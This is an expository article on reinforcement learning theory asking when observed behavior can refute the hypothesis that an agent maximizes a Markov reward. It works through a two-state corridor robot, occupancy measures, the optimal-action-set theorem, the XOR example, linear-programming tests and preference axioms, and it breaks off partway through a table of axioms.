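# What observed behavior can show about maximizing a Markov reward

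## The question and the terms it needs

Researchers in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, describe an agent as choosing its actions to maximize a reward, a number that scores what it does at each step. Economists describe people in much the same way, but call the quantity utility. An observer usually sees only the actions and has to infer the reward from them. Suppose a robot turns left at a junction in a corridor on Monday and right at the same junction on Tuesday. Does that show it is not maximizing a reward?

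It is easy to answer no if the reward may depend on the date or on the robot's past. For example, a robot that turns left on Mondays and right on Tuesdays maximizes a reward that gives it a point for doing so. The hypothesis is more demanding when the reward may depend only on the robot's current state and action. If the junction is the same state on both days, a left turn must earn the same reward on both days, and so must a right turn. We can then calculate whether both choices can still be best.

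### The terms, with numbers

An *environment* is a Markov decision process without its reward. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, a start state, a discount factor, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

The robot's environment has two states, the junction and a loading dock, and two actions, left and right. From the junction, left leads to the dock, and right leads around a patrol loop back to the junction. At the dock, left delivers a parcel and returns the robot to the junction, while right keeps it waiting there. All four transitions are certain. The robot starts at the junction. The *discount factor*, written γ, is 1/2, so a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away counts for a quarter.

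A *Markov reward* assigns a number R(s, a) to each state s and action a (or to the state alone), regardless of what happened earlier. Here a patrol earns 1, a delivery earns 3, and the other two actions earn 0.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomizes. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on, and the value of the start state is the policy's expected return. Under the policy "always deliver", which goes left in both states, the junction's value is half the dock's, and the dock's value is 3 plus half the junction's. The junction therefore has value 2 and the dock has value 4.

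The *Q-value* of an action is the reward for taking it now plus the discounted value of what follows. With the values just found, left at the junction has the Q-value 0 + 4/2 = 2, and right has 1 + 2/2 = 2. At the dock, delivering has 3 + 2/2 = 4 and waiting has 0 + 4/2 = 2. No action beats the one that the policy takes, so "always deliver" is optimal. The *Bellman equation* states this test in general:

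V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P is their probability. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the equation has exactly one solution, which we can find by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. From a guess of zero, the values of junction and dock go to 1 and 3, then 1.5 and 3.5, then 1.75 and 3.75. The remaining error halves each round, and the limits are 2 and 4.

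We can answer the question about Monday and Tuesday from the Q-values, at least for this reward. Both exits from the junction are worth exactly 2, so the robot loses nothing by going left one day and right the next, and it maximizes its reward even if it alternates forever. The robot also gains nothing from the memory that alternating requires, because *some* stationary policy always does as well as the best policy with memory. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) states this standard result as a lemma.

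A second way to compute the return uses occupancies, and it is more convenient for an observer who does not know the reward. The *occupancy* of a state and action is the expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state, with each occasion discounted by how late it comes. "Always deliver" goes left at the junction at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the occupancy of going left there is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. It delivers on the steps between, with an occupancy of 2/3. The table gives the occupancies of five policies, with the reward for each column in the first row.

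| Policy | Junction, left | Junction, right | Dock, left | Dock, right | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Reward* | *0* | *1* | *3* | *0* | |
| Always deliver | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |
| Always patrol | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss a fair coin at the junction, deliver at the dock | 4/5 | 4/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 2 |
| Alternate left and right at the junction, deliver at the dock | 8/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 2 |
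| Go to the dock and wait there | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The occupancies in every row add up to 2. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that the sum is always 1/(1 − γ). The return is the sum of each occupancy multiplied by the reward above it. For the alternating robot, that is 0 · 8/7 + 1 · 2/7 + 3 · 4/7 = 2. The return is thus the dot product of the occupancies and the rewards, and Skalse and Abate (2024) use this in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* to split the problem in two. The environment and the policy determine the occupancies, and the reward only determines how they are weighted.

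According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the occupancies of the deterministic stationary policies span a solid with flat faces that contains the occupancies of all stationary policies. Finding the best policy therefore means maximizing a linear function over this solid. The alternating robot's occupancy also lies in the solid, since its row is 6/7 of the "always deliver" row plus 1/7 of the "always patrol" row. A robot with no memory that goes left at the junction with probability 4/5 has the same row, so the two robots have the same return under every Markov reward even though they behave differently.

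### Rationalizing and strictly rationalizing

A reward *rationalizes* behavior if the behavior is optimal under it, ties allowed. It *strictly rationalizes* the behavior if every alternative that differs from it in a reachable state is worse. Only reachable states count because a robot that always patrols never reaches the dock, so what it would do there cannot change its return. The reward in the table rationalizes "always deliver" but not strictly, since patrolling is just as good. If the reward for a patrol is cut from 1 to 0, the new reward strictly rationalizes "always deliver", because turning right at the junction then has a Q-value of 1, against 2 for turning left. The alternating robot's return falls to 12/7 under the new reward. No Markov reward strictly rationalizes alternation, because its return is always a weighted average of the returns from delivering and patrolling, and an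 average cannot exceed both. So the right turn on Tuesday is no evidence against the claim that the robot maximizes some Markov reward, but it does refute the claim that the robot's behavior is the single best under one.

### What the observer has to go on

The observer saw the robot make two choices at one junction. Other observers have more data, and how much a Markov reward has to explain depends on the data available.

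The least informative record of behavior is a single run, which lists the states the agent passed through and the actions it took. It does not show what the agent would do in states it did not enter, or whether an action came from a fixed rule, from memory or from random choice. If the observer already knows the reward, a run can still be evidence that the agent was not maximizing it. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (2011) describes an audit that adds a prohibitive penalty for every departure from the actions in the run, then compares the best attainable value with and without the penalty. The comparison shows whether any optimal strategy could have produced the run.

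A full policy specifies what the agent would do in every state. Nobody observes one directly, but most of the proofs assume it, and it turns the hypothesis into a list of inequalities. In the inequalities below, a and b are the unknown rewards for left and right at the junction, and c and d are those for left and right at the dock. From the table, "always deliver" does at least as well as "always patrol" if 2a + c ≥ 3b, and at least as well as waiting at the dock if a + 2c ≥ 3d. The policy gives no other information about the four numbers. In inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behavior, the solutions of such a system are called the feasible set. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) defines this set as all the rewards compatible with the observed policy under an assumed model of behavior.

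Someone may also have comparisons between policies or between trajectories (sequences of states and actions). These comparisons can include behavior that is not optimal. If the robot's owner prefers patrolling to waiting at the dock, then 2b > a + d, even if the owner likes some third policy better than either. Skalse and Abate think comparisons are the more informative standard for a reward that a designer intends to use for training. In complex environments, training will rarely find the best policy, so the reward has to rank suboptimal policies correctly too.

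Finally, the observer may see the same agent in several environments. Suppose builders reroute the patrol loop so that it ends at the dock. Both exits now lead to the same place, and a robot that still goes left must have a reward with a ≥ b. The reward in the table, with a = 0 and b = 1, fails that condition, although it fitted the robot's behavior before the building work. Economists' tests of revealed preference use this kind of data, but with changes in prices instead of corridors. The test assumes that the builders changed the corridor and left the reward alone, which the behavior alone cannot establish.

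### Why the answer matters

If every possible behavior maximizes some reward, then calling something a reward maximizer gives no information about it. This worry has come up repeatedly in arguments about whether advanced AI systems will pursue goals. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to one such argument, arguing that any behavior maximizes the expectation of some utility function. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) concludes that he is broadly right, though the matter is less simple than he makes it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches. The creature perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to anything else.

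That utility function scores whole histories. A Markov reward cannot do this because it has to give the same number to the same twitch in the same state. How far the objection applies to Markov rewards is therefore an open question, but part of it certainly does. A reward of zero everywhere makes all behavior optimal, as *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out in passing. In some environments, all behavior is optimal whatever the reward. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) considers the hypothesis that a stone wants cheese. The stone cannot move, so its random behavior and its optimal behavior are the same.

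One response is to require more than a reward that fits the behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) credits a system with a goal to the degree that the goal predicts the system's behavior better than a uniformly random guess. A mouse that faces one choice between two directions scores 0.69, the maximum for such a choice, if it always moves toward the cheese, and 0.19 if it does so four times in five. A stone scores zero because it makes no choices to predict.

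Economists also care about this question because they want to predict behavior. Rawat and Rust cite a model of Danish car owners. Researchers inferred the owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used the model to forecast what people would do under tax rates Denmark had never tried. A reward that only restates past choices can't support such a forecast.

Several kinds of evidence bear on this question, and they establish different things. A proof can cover every Markov reward at once, as the averaging argument about the alternating robot did. But it assumes that the transition probabilities and the policy are known exactly, and it cannot show that any actual robot or person fits the description.

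Field data describe actual people but omit much of what those people knew. Rawat and Rust observe that different individuals in the same recorded state typically make different choices, which a single deterministic policy cannot explain. Econometricians therefore assume that each person also responds to something unrecorded. If the model fits badly, either the reward or that assumption may be wrong, and the data alone do not show which.

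An experimenter is better placed because they can set the transition probabilities, change them and watch the same subject again. They still can't be sure whether the subject understood the change, or whether the change affected what the subject wanted as well as what the subject could get.

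## One environment: which policies can be exactly the optimal ones

Even an observer who knows the robot's environment and its full policy cannot prove that no Markov reward rationalizes that policy. Any constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes all behavior optimal.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, including the robot's. If the robot's policy is stationary and deterministic, there is always also a reward under which it beats the alternatives. This *indicator reward* is 1 for the action that the policy takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The robot then earns 1 at every step, and its return of 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any behavior could earn. An alternative loses γᵗ if it takes a different action at step t, so every alternative with some chance of departing from the policy earns strictly less. For "always deliver", the indicator reward is 1 for going left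 in either state. The policy's return is then 2, compared with 1 for going to the dock and waiting there and 0 for patrolling.

The argument doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so a stationary deterministic policy in a single environment can never refute the hypothesis, even in its strict form. Skalse and Abate call the search for a reward "rather trivial" in this case. A single run can't refute the hypothesis either if the robot never takes two different actions in the same state, because some stationary deterministic policy then fits the run.

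The creature that only twitches therefore also maximizes a Markov reward. But unlike utility functions over whole histories, the indicator reward works only for agents that do the same thing each time a state recurs.

### The optimal-action-set theorem

A reward can have several optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate prove which sets of policies can be exactly the optimal ones. Each such set consists of all the policies that take only allowed actions, where every state has at least one allowed action. Conversely, any choice of allowed actions with at least one per state gives the set of optimal policies for some reward. The allowed actions in a state are its *optimal-action set*, the actions that tie for best there.

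The first half of the proof needs only a variant of the indicator reward that gives 0 for allowed actions and −1 for all others. A policy that takes only allowed actions earns 0, and a policy with any chance of taking another action earns less.

For the second half, start from an arbitrary reward. Let V(s) and Q(s, a) be the values and Q-values when the agent acts optimally from then on. The gap V(s) − Q(s, a) is what the agent gives up by taking a. It is zero for the best actions and positive for the rest. Skalse and Abate rely on the fact that all optimal policies share the same Q-values, so that one list of best actions serves for all of them. We can see why this list decides everything by adding up the gaps:

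V(start) − return = Σ occupancy(s, a) · [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

The formula holds because, along any run, the discounted sum adds the value of each later state once and subtracts it once, leaving only the value of the start state and the rewards. No term on the right is negative, so a policy is optimal exactly when it never takes an action with a positive gap.

We can check this in the corridor. Under its original reward, waiting at the dock has a gap of 4 − 2 = 2. A robot that goes to the dock and waits there has an occupancy of 1 for waiting, so its return is 2 less than the best return of 2, which is 0.

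The same example shows that the theorem needs a condition that Skalse and Abate leave out. They judge a policy by its return from the start, which doesn't depend on what a patrolling robot would do at the dock. Of the four deterministic policies, all but "left and wait" are then optimal. No choice of allowed actions produces exactly these three, because they include both turns and both dock actions, so "left and wait" would have to be allowed too.

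*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) draws the distinction that fixes this. A policy that is optimal from a given start need not take good actions in states it doesn't visit, but a stationary policy that is *uniformly* optimal, meaning optimal from every start, must take good actions everywhere. The theorem holds if we judge policies from every state, or if the robot reaches every state whatever it does.

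### Two actions in the same state

If an optimal robot sometimes goes left at the junction and sometimes right, both actions must have a gap of zero. Because they tie, every way of choosing between them is optimal, including always going left, always going right, tossing a coin, going by the day of the week, or following any rule that depends on the past. As with the alternating robot, seeing a second action in the same state rules out only strict rationalization, but the observer now knows that the reward makes the two actions exactly equal in value.

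We can measure how much. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* gives a formula for all the rewards that rationalize a policy which reaches every state. Pick any number V(s) for each state and set

R(s, a) = V(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) − penalty(s, a)

The penalty is zero for every action that the policy takes with positive probability, and zero or more for the others. The formula gives the corridor's rewards if V is 2 at the junction and 4 at the dock, and the penalty for waiting is 2. The rewards are then 2 − 4/2 = 0 for left at the junction, 2 − 2/2 = 1 for right, 4 − 2/2 = 3 for delivering, and 4 − 4/2 − 2 = 0 for waiting.

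For "always deliver", the observer can freely choose four numbers, two values and two penalties, which is as many as there are rewards. If the robot uses both exits from the junction, the observer can choose only three, because the penalty for turning right has to be zero. Each additional action the policy uses in a state removes one degree of freedom. If someone drew the four rewards at random from a continuous distribution, the chance of an exact tie between actions would be zero.

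Ties also depend on the discount factor. In the corridor, delivering forever has a return of 3γ/(1 − γ²) and patrolling forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ). These are equal only at γ = 1/2, with patrolling better below that and delivering better above it. *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, in general, the discount factors from 0 up to 1 split into finitely many intervals for a fixed reward, and the set of optimal policies stays the same throughout each interval. So an observer who knew both the reward and that γ was 0.6 could refute the claim that the alternating robot maximizes that reward, but an observer who didn't know the reward could not, because raising the reward for a patrol from 1 to 1.125 restores the tie.

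Behavior that depends on the past may have a good reason that no Markov reward captures. Skalse and Abate describe an agent with two rewards that wants to keep the smaller of its two totals as large as possible. When it can add to either total, the better choice depends on how much of each it already has. A Markov reward can make switching between the two actions optimal only if it makes them tie, and then always adding to the same total is also optimal.

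Random choice raises the same difficulty. Skalse and Abate give the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Any reward that makes this optimal must make all three actions equally good, so always playing rock is optimal too. In the real game, an opponent will notice a player who always plays rock. An environment with fixed transition probabilities has no opponent who adapts, so being unpredictable has no advantage.

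*Combinations and Mixtures of Optimal Policies in Unichain Markov Decision Processes* proves a counterpart for agents that maximize their average reward per step instead of discounted reward, in environments where every stationary policy eventually settles into a single group of recurring states. The proof first shows that if two optimal policies differ in one state, any random mixture of their actions in that state is also optimal. It then treats the mixture as a new action and repeats the argument for the remaining states.

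### Counting the possible sets

The smallest interesting case has two states with two actions each. The rerouted corridor, in which both exits from the junction lead to the dock, is a good example because the robot reaches both states whatever it does. LR is the policy that goes left at the junction and right at the dock, and LL, RL and RR are named the same way. These four policies form 15 non-empty sets. The theorem allows three choices at each state (left only, right only, or both), so only 3 × 3 = 9 of the 15 sets can be exactly the optimal deterministic policies of some reward. These are the four single policies, the four pairs that agree in one state and differ in the other, and the full set.

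| Set of policies | In words | Policies that would also be optimal |
|---|---|---|
| LR, RL | A different action in each state | LL, RR |
| LL, RR | The same action in both states | LR, RL |
| LL, LR, RL | Left in at least one state | RR |
| LR, RL, RR | Right in at least one state | LL |
| LL, LR, RR | Anything but right, then left | RL |
| LL, RL, RR | Anything but left, then right | LR |

The first row is known as the XOR example, after the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. If LR and RL are both optimal, then left and right tie at both the junction and the dock, because the reward cannot make the best action at the dock depend on the robot's action at the junction. The last row is the set that was optimal in the original corridor, where a patrolling robot never reached the dock. After the builders' work, every policy reaches the dock, so no reward can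 make exactly this set optimal.

If the robot uses LR on some days and RL on others, and never LL or RR, that doesn't refute the claim that it maximizes a Markov reward. All four policies may be equally good, and the robot may just have a habit of using two of them. Refuting the claim also requires the premise that LL and RR are *worse* for the robot. Its owner may know this if the set specifies what the robot should do, but someone who only watches the robot has to assume it.

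The share of policy sets that can be exactly the optimal ones falls very quickly as environments grow. With n states and k actions, (2ᵏ − 1)ⁿ of the 2^(kⁿ) − 1 sets qualify. That is 27 of 255 for three states and two actions, and 2,401 of about 2.4 × 10²⁴ for four states and three actions.

Skalse and Abate use the instruction "always move in the same direction" as an example of a set of policies that cannot be exactly the optimal ones, as does *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). On a grid where the state is the robot's position, four policies follow this instruction, one for each direction. If all four are optimal from every cell, then all four directions tie in every cell, and any wandering path is also optimal. On a grid of nine cells, making the four intended policies optimal therefore makes all 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies optimal.

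This example again depends on judging the policies from every cell. If the robot always starts in the middle of the grid and its moves never fail, a reward can penalize turning, because the direction in which the robot set out can be inferred from its position. The reward penalizes every move except left in the cells directly to the left of the start, and it treats the cells directly to the right, above and below in the same way. Every optimal run then keeps to one direction.

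Geometrically, the occupancies that maximize a linear return always form a whole face of the solid of occupancies: a corner, an edge, a side, or the entire solid. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026) uses this fact to study problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards that change between episodes. According to *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021), if the agent observes the state fully, these faces fit together in the same way as the faces of the set of stationary policies. Each face of that set is defined by a non-empty set of allowed actions for each state, which gives the theorem again. This correspondence also requires every state to be reachable under every policy, so that no two policies share an occupancy.

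In the rerouted corridor, the solid is a flat figure with four corners, one for each deterministic policy. The corners, the four sides and the interior make nine in total. LR and RL are at opposite corners, so the line between them is a diagonal. A linear function can be highest along the whole diagonal only if it is equally high everywhere on the figure. In the original corridor, RL and RR have the same occupancy, so two corners merge and the figure is a triangle.

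### Sets of acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues consider a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and wants a reward that will lead a learning agent, Bob, to do it. One way to specify the task is as a *set of acceptable policies*, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies. They prove that in some environments, no Markov reward works for some of these sets. Their main example is XOR, for which no Markov reward works even if Alice can also choose the transition probabilities or the discount factor. They prove similar results for orderings of policies and of trajectories.

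*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) gives an informal version of this result in which every finite environment has an impossible set. That is false for an environment with a single state, where a deterministic policy is just an action and a reward can make any non-empty set of actions the best ones. The claim is true when at least two states offer a choice of actions.

Abel and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a reward can fit a set of acceptable policies. Under *equal* realization, which is the theorem's criterion, all acceptable policies are optimal and all others are worse. *Range* realization only requires every acceptable policy to have a higher return than every unacceptable one, so the acceptable policies may have different returns. In the rerouted corridor, the set LL, LR, RL, which excludes only going right in both states, fails the equal criterion but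 meets the range criterion. If going left earns 1 in either state and going right earns 0, the returns are 2 for LL, 1 for LR and 2/3 for RL, against 0 for RR.

Range realization is a reasonable aim for a designer who will accept policies that are good enough. It is less useful to our observer, because an agent that follows RL under this reward gets a third of what it could have got, and so isn't maximizing the reward. XOR fails both criteria, as does another example from Abel and colleagues, a set that contains one policy but excludes a second that differs from it only in an unreachable state.

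Abel and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity subject to linear constraints, to find out whether a reward exists for a given set of acceptable policies. The unknowns are the rewards and a margin ε. The program first computes the occupancies of the relevant policies. It then finds the largest ε for which all acceptable policies have the same return and all unacceptable ones have a return at least ε lower. If this ε is positive, the program has found a suitable reward, and otherwise none exists.

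Comparing against every unacceptable policy would take too long, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The program therefore uses only the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. In an environment with four states and three actions, an acceptable policy has at most 8 neighbors on the fringe, out of 81 policies. (Abel and colleagues bound the size of the fringe by the number of actions times the number of acceptable policies. The bound should also include the number of states, but the program remains small.)

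It is enough to compare the acceptable policies with the fringe because an agent can get from any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, improving each time. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every policy in the fringe. If the optimal policy were unacceptable, a path of improvements to it from an acceptable policy would have to enter the fringe, but that step would lower the return. So the optimal policy is acceptable. Any unacceptable policy then has a path of improvements into the acceptable set, and the last policy on the path before it enters the set is in the fringe. The starting policy is no better than that fringe policy, so it is worse than every acceptable one.

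For XOR in the rerouted corridor, the fringe consists of LL and RR. As before, a and b are the rewards for left and right at the junction. The comparison between LR and RR requires ε ≤ a − b, since the two policies differ only in their turn at the junction. The comparison between RL and LL requires ε ≤ 4/3 · (b − a), because robots following these two policies keep returning to the junction and have an occupancy of 4/3 there. At least one of the two right-hand sides is always zero or negative, so ε cannot be positive.

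Abel and colleagues then ran the program on random sets of policies to see how often a reward exists, using 200 sets for each data point. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and each set contained two policies. They varied, one at a time, the number of actions, the number of states, the discount factor, the size of the set, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another.

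In nearly all conditions, some of the sets had no reward that realized them. Range realization succeeded clearly more often than equal realization. Larger sets were less likely to have such a reward, and the most striking decline came when the policies within a set were more spread out. The researchers warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they used.

The theorem explains the effect of spread. Two policies can be exactly the optimal ones only if they differ in a single state, because differing in two states produces XOR. If the agent reaches all four states whatever it does, 324 of the 3,240 possible pairs of policies (one in ten) meet this condition. When the spread is zero, the set contains only one policy, and the indicator reward always works.

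These fractions depend on how the experimenter draws the sets, and a designer's wishes or an animal's habits are not random draws from all pairs of policies. The experiment supports the claim that impossible sets are common among arbitrary ones, but it doesn't estimate how often people want them. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* (2022) proposes treating an impossible set as a possible sign that the designer's description of the state leaves something out. For instance, XOR becomes possible if the state at the dock includes the robot's last turn.

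In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues designed a reward for a specific set of policies and used it to train an agent on a small grid with a goal cell and a fire cell. The agent slipped sideways 35 percent of the time. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Under them, an agent next to the fire chose moves that could not lead into the fire and relied on slipping to make progress. Over 50 runs, Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, quickly found an acceptable policy under the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, its policy remained slightly different from the acceptable ones, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

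### Separating acceptable from unacceptable policies

The linear program tests one set of policies at a time. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives a general condition for a slightly weaker goal, finding a reward and a threshold such that every acceptable policy reaches the threshold and no unacceptable policy does. As in range realization, the acceptable policies need not be optimal. If each policy's occupancies are treated as a point, a suitable reward exists exactly when no weighted average of the acceptable points is also a weighted average of the unacceptable ones. This is because a reward with a threshold defines a flat boundary between the two groups of points, and no flat boundary can separate groups that share a weighted average.

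For XOR, the regions are the two diagonals of the four-cornered figure, and these diagonals cross. The table lists the occupancies in the rerouted corridor at γ = 1/2.

| Policy | Junction, left | Junction, right | Dock, left | Dock, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR (acceptable) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| RL (acceptable) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| LL (unacceptable) | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| RR (unacceptable) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
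| *4/7 of LR plus 3/7 of RL* | *4/7* | *4/7* | *2/7* | *4/7* |
| *3/7 of LL plus 4/7 of RR* | *4/7* | *4/7* | *2/7* | *4/7* |

The last two rows are identical, so for any reward, a weighted average of the acceptable policies' returns equals a weighted average of the unacceptable policies' returns. The acceptable policies therefore can't both have higher returns than the unacceptable ones. Anyone can check this by multiplication, without searching through rewards.

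Miura also considers several Markov rewards, where a policy is acceptable only if it reaches a separate threshold for each. XOR then becomes possible with two rewards. Let the first give 1 for each right turn and the second give −1. The discounted number of right turns is 0 for LL, 1 for LR, 4/3 for RL and 2 for RR. Thresholds of 1/2 on the first reward and −3/2 on the second therefore accept only LR and RL. Miura uses the same construction in an example with a discount factor of 0.9.

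The condition for several rewards is much easier to meet, because it only requires that no unacceptable point be a weighted average of acceptable ones. The point of a deterministic policy is a corner of the solid, and a corner is never a weighted average of other points. So every set of deterministic policies meets the condition, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancies as an unacceptable one. It may take as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. A hypothesis that allows that many rewards fits every such set, so an observer cannot use these sets to test it.

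Using several Markov rewards, each with a threshold, still has a limit when policies can randomize. Suppose the owner of the original corridor's robot accepts "always deliver" and "always patrol" but objects to a robot that tosses a coin at the junction. The coin-tossing robot's occupancies are 3/5 of the first policy's plus 2/5 of the second's, so its return under any Markov reward is the same weighted average of their returns. It therefore reaches every threshold that both of them reach, and the owner cannot exclude it by adding more rewards.

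## Comparisons between policies and between trajectories

If an agent follows a stationary deterministic policy, its best choice alone cannot refute the hypothesis, because the indicator reward always explains it. An observer learns more from how the agent ranks the options it turned down. The observer can ask the agent for this ranking, or take away the favorite option and see what the agent does instead. Each comparison adds an inequality that the same few rewards must satisfy. The agents in the examples below are people who compare plans, such as the robot's owner.

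### Cycles of preference

Suppose the owner of the original corridor's robot prefers delivering to patrolling, patrolling to waiting at the dock, and waiting at the dock to delivering. As before, a and b are the rewards for left and right at the junction, and c and d are those for left and right at the dock. The occupancies turn the three preferences into three inequalities:

4/3·a + 2/3·c > 2b

2b > a + d

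a + d > 4/3·a + 2/3·c

The same three returns appear on both sides, so adding the inequalities would make a number greater than itself. No reward can satisfy all three. For the same reason, no reward can satisfy a cycle of any length in which at least one step is strict, even if the others are ties.

This argument relies only on each plan having a single number, so it also rules out utility functions over whole histories, which could explain the creature that only twitches. Economists test consumer choice by looking for similar cycles among purchases. In both cases, the observer has to assume that the person's preferences didn't change between the first comparison and the last.

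### Repetition and alternation

An ordering with no cycle can fail too. Suppose a painter paints two shutters, one after the other, and can paint each of them red (action x) or blue (action y). The environment has only one state, so nothing in the state records the color of the first shutter. The painter wants the shutters to match, and prefers both xx and yy to both xy and yx. These preferences contain no cycle, and a utility of 1 for matching shutters and 0 for others fits them. A Markov reward, however, has to give red the same number r(x) on either shutter, and blue the same number r(y):

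- xx returns r(x) + γ·r(x)
- yy returns r(y) + γ·r(y)
- xy returns r(x) + γ·r(y)
- yx returns r(y) + γ·r(x)

The returns of xx and yy have the same sum as the returns of xy and yx, namely (1 + γ)·(r(x) + r(y)). If both matching pairs had higher returns than both mismatched pairs, the first sum would be larger, so no reward and discount factor can produce the painter's preferences. Letting the reward depend on the step doesn't help, because each sum would still contain both first-step rewards and both second-step rewards.

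Two of the painter's comparisons are already enough. Preferring xx to xy requires γ·r(x) > γ·r(y), and preferring yy to yx requires the opposite.

If the painter finishes one house in red and the next in blue, the painter may still be maximizing a Markov reward, because the two colors may be worth the same. The same was true of the robot that used only LR and RL. To rule out a Markov reward, the observer needs evidence that the preferences are strict, such as a sacrifice. Suppose the painter pays a small fee to match the first shutter, whichever color it is. If paying the fee lowers the reward by a fixed amount, then each color must be worth more than the other by at least the fee, which is impossible.

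### Orderings as tasks

Abel and colleagues study orderings as a way for their designer, Alice, to specify a task. They point out that naming a goal doesn't specify enough about bad behavior. On their grid with a fire, "reach the goal quickly" leaves open whether walking into the fire is worse than never leaving the start. Alice can settle this with a *policy ordering*, a partial ordering of the deterministic policies, meaning that she may leave some pairs uncompared. A reward realizes the ordering if the policies' returns from the start state match every comparison she makes, including ties. A *trajectory ordering* compares sequences of N state-action pairs from the start state, and a reward realizes it if their discounted N-step returns match her comparisons.

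They prove that some orderings of policies and some orderings of trajectories can't be realized by any Markov reward. The XOR example proves this for policies, because a set of acceptable policies is an ordering with two ranks. For trajectories, they use the first two steps of the same example and rank left-right and right-left above left-left and right-right. This reverses the painter's preference, in an environment with two states, and the four returns cancel in the same way.

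A version of the linear program for sets of acceptable policies decides each case, with Alice's comparisons as its constraints. A strict comparison requires one return to exceed another by at least the margin ε, and a tie requires two returns to be equal. The rewards must stay within a fixed range because doubling them would double ε. Trajectories are simpler because the sequence directly gives the discounted number of times each action occurs.

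The running time is polynomial in the length of Alice's list, but the list can be very long. A full ranking of the policies for 20 states and two actions has over a million entries.

If no reward fits the comparisons, then by a standard result about linear inequalities, some set of non-negative weights makes the comparisons add up to a contradiction. These weights are a *refutation certificate*, a short proof that anyone can check by arithmetic. For the cycle above, every weight is 1.

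The rerouted corridor shows how much more a ranking reveals than a best choice. At γ = 1/2, its four policies have these returns:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| LL | 4/3·a + 2/3·c |
| LR | a + d |
| RL | 4/3·b + 2/3·c |
| RR | b + d |

Suppose the owner ranks LL first, RR second, and the other two last. The indicator reward makes LL the best policy, but no Markov reward produces the whole ranking. Preferring LL to RL requires 4/3·(a − b) > 0, and preferring RR to LR requires b − a > 0. Multiplying the first inequality by 3 and the second by 4, then adding them, gives 0 > 0, which is false. Any of the four policies can be the single best one under some Markov reward, but only 10 of the 24 rankings without ties come from a Markov reward.

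In some of those 10, the better action at the dock depends on what the robot does at the junction. For example, a reward of 1 for going left at the junction, 1/4 for waiting at the dock and 0 for everything else gives returns of 4/3 for LL, 5/4 for LR, 1/4 for RR and 0 for RL. Going left at the dock is then better for a robot that goes left at the junction and worse for one that goes right there. This is possible because going left at the dock takes the robot back to the junction, so its action at the junction comes later. A Markov reward can make the value of an action depend on what the agent will do later, but not on what it did earlier.

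The observer also has to know what people compare when they judge part of a trajectory. According to *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), they may include the value they expect from the state where that part ends. In the original corridor, going left from the junction earns 0 and patrolling earns 1, but someone who also counts what follows will find both worth 2. An observer who assumes that this person compared only one-step returns will wrongly conclude that the two rewards are equal. The XOR refutation still holds, because one trajectory on each side ends at the junction and the other at the dock, so the values of the end states cancel too.

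### The axioms behind a Markov reward

We can ask what all orderings that come from a Markov reward have in common, instead of testing one ordering at a time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) answers this with five axioms for preferences between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over finite trajectories. Four of the axioms come from the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and the fifth, which concerns time, is new.

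| Axiom | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C | The owner's cycle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | A limit on average battery use |
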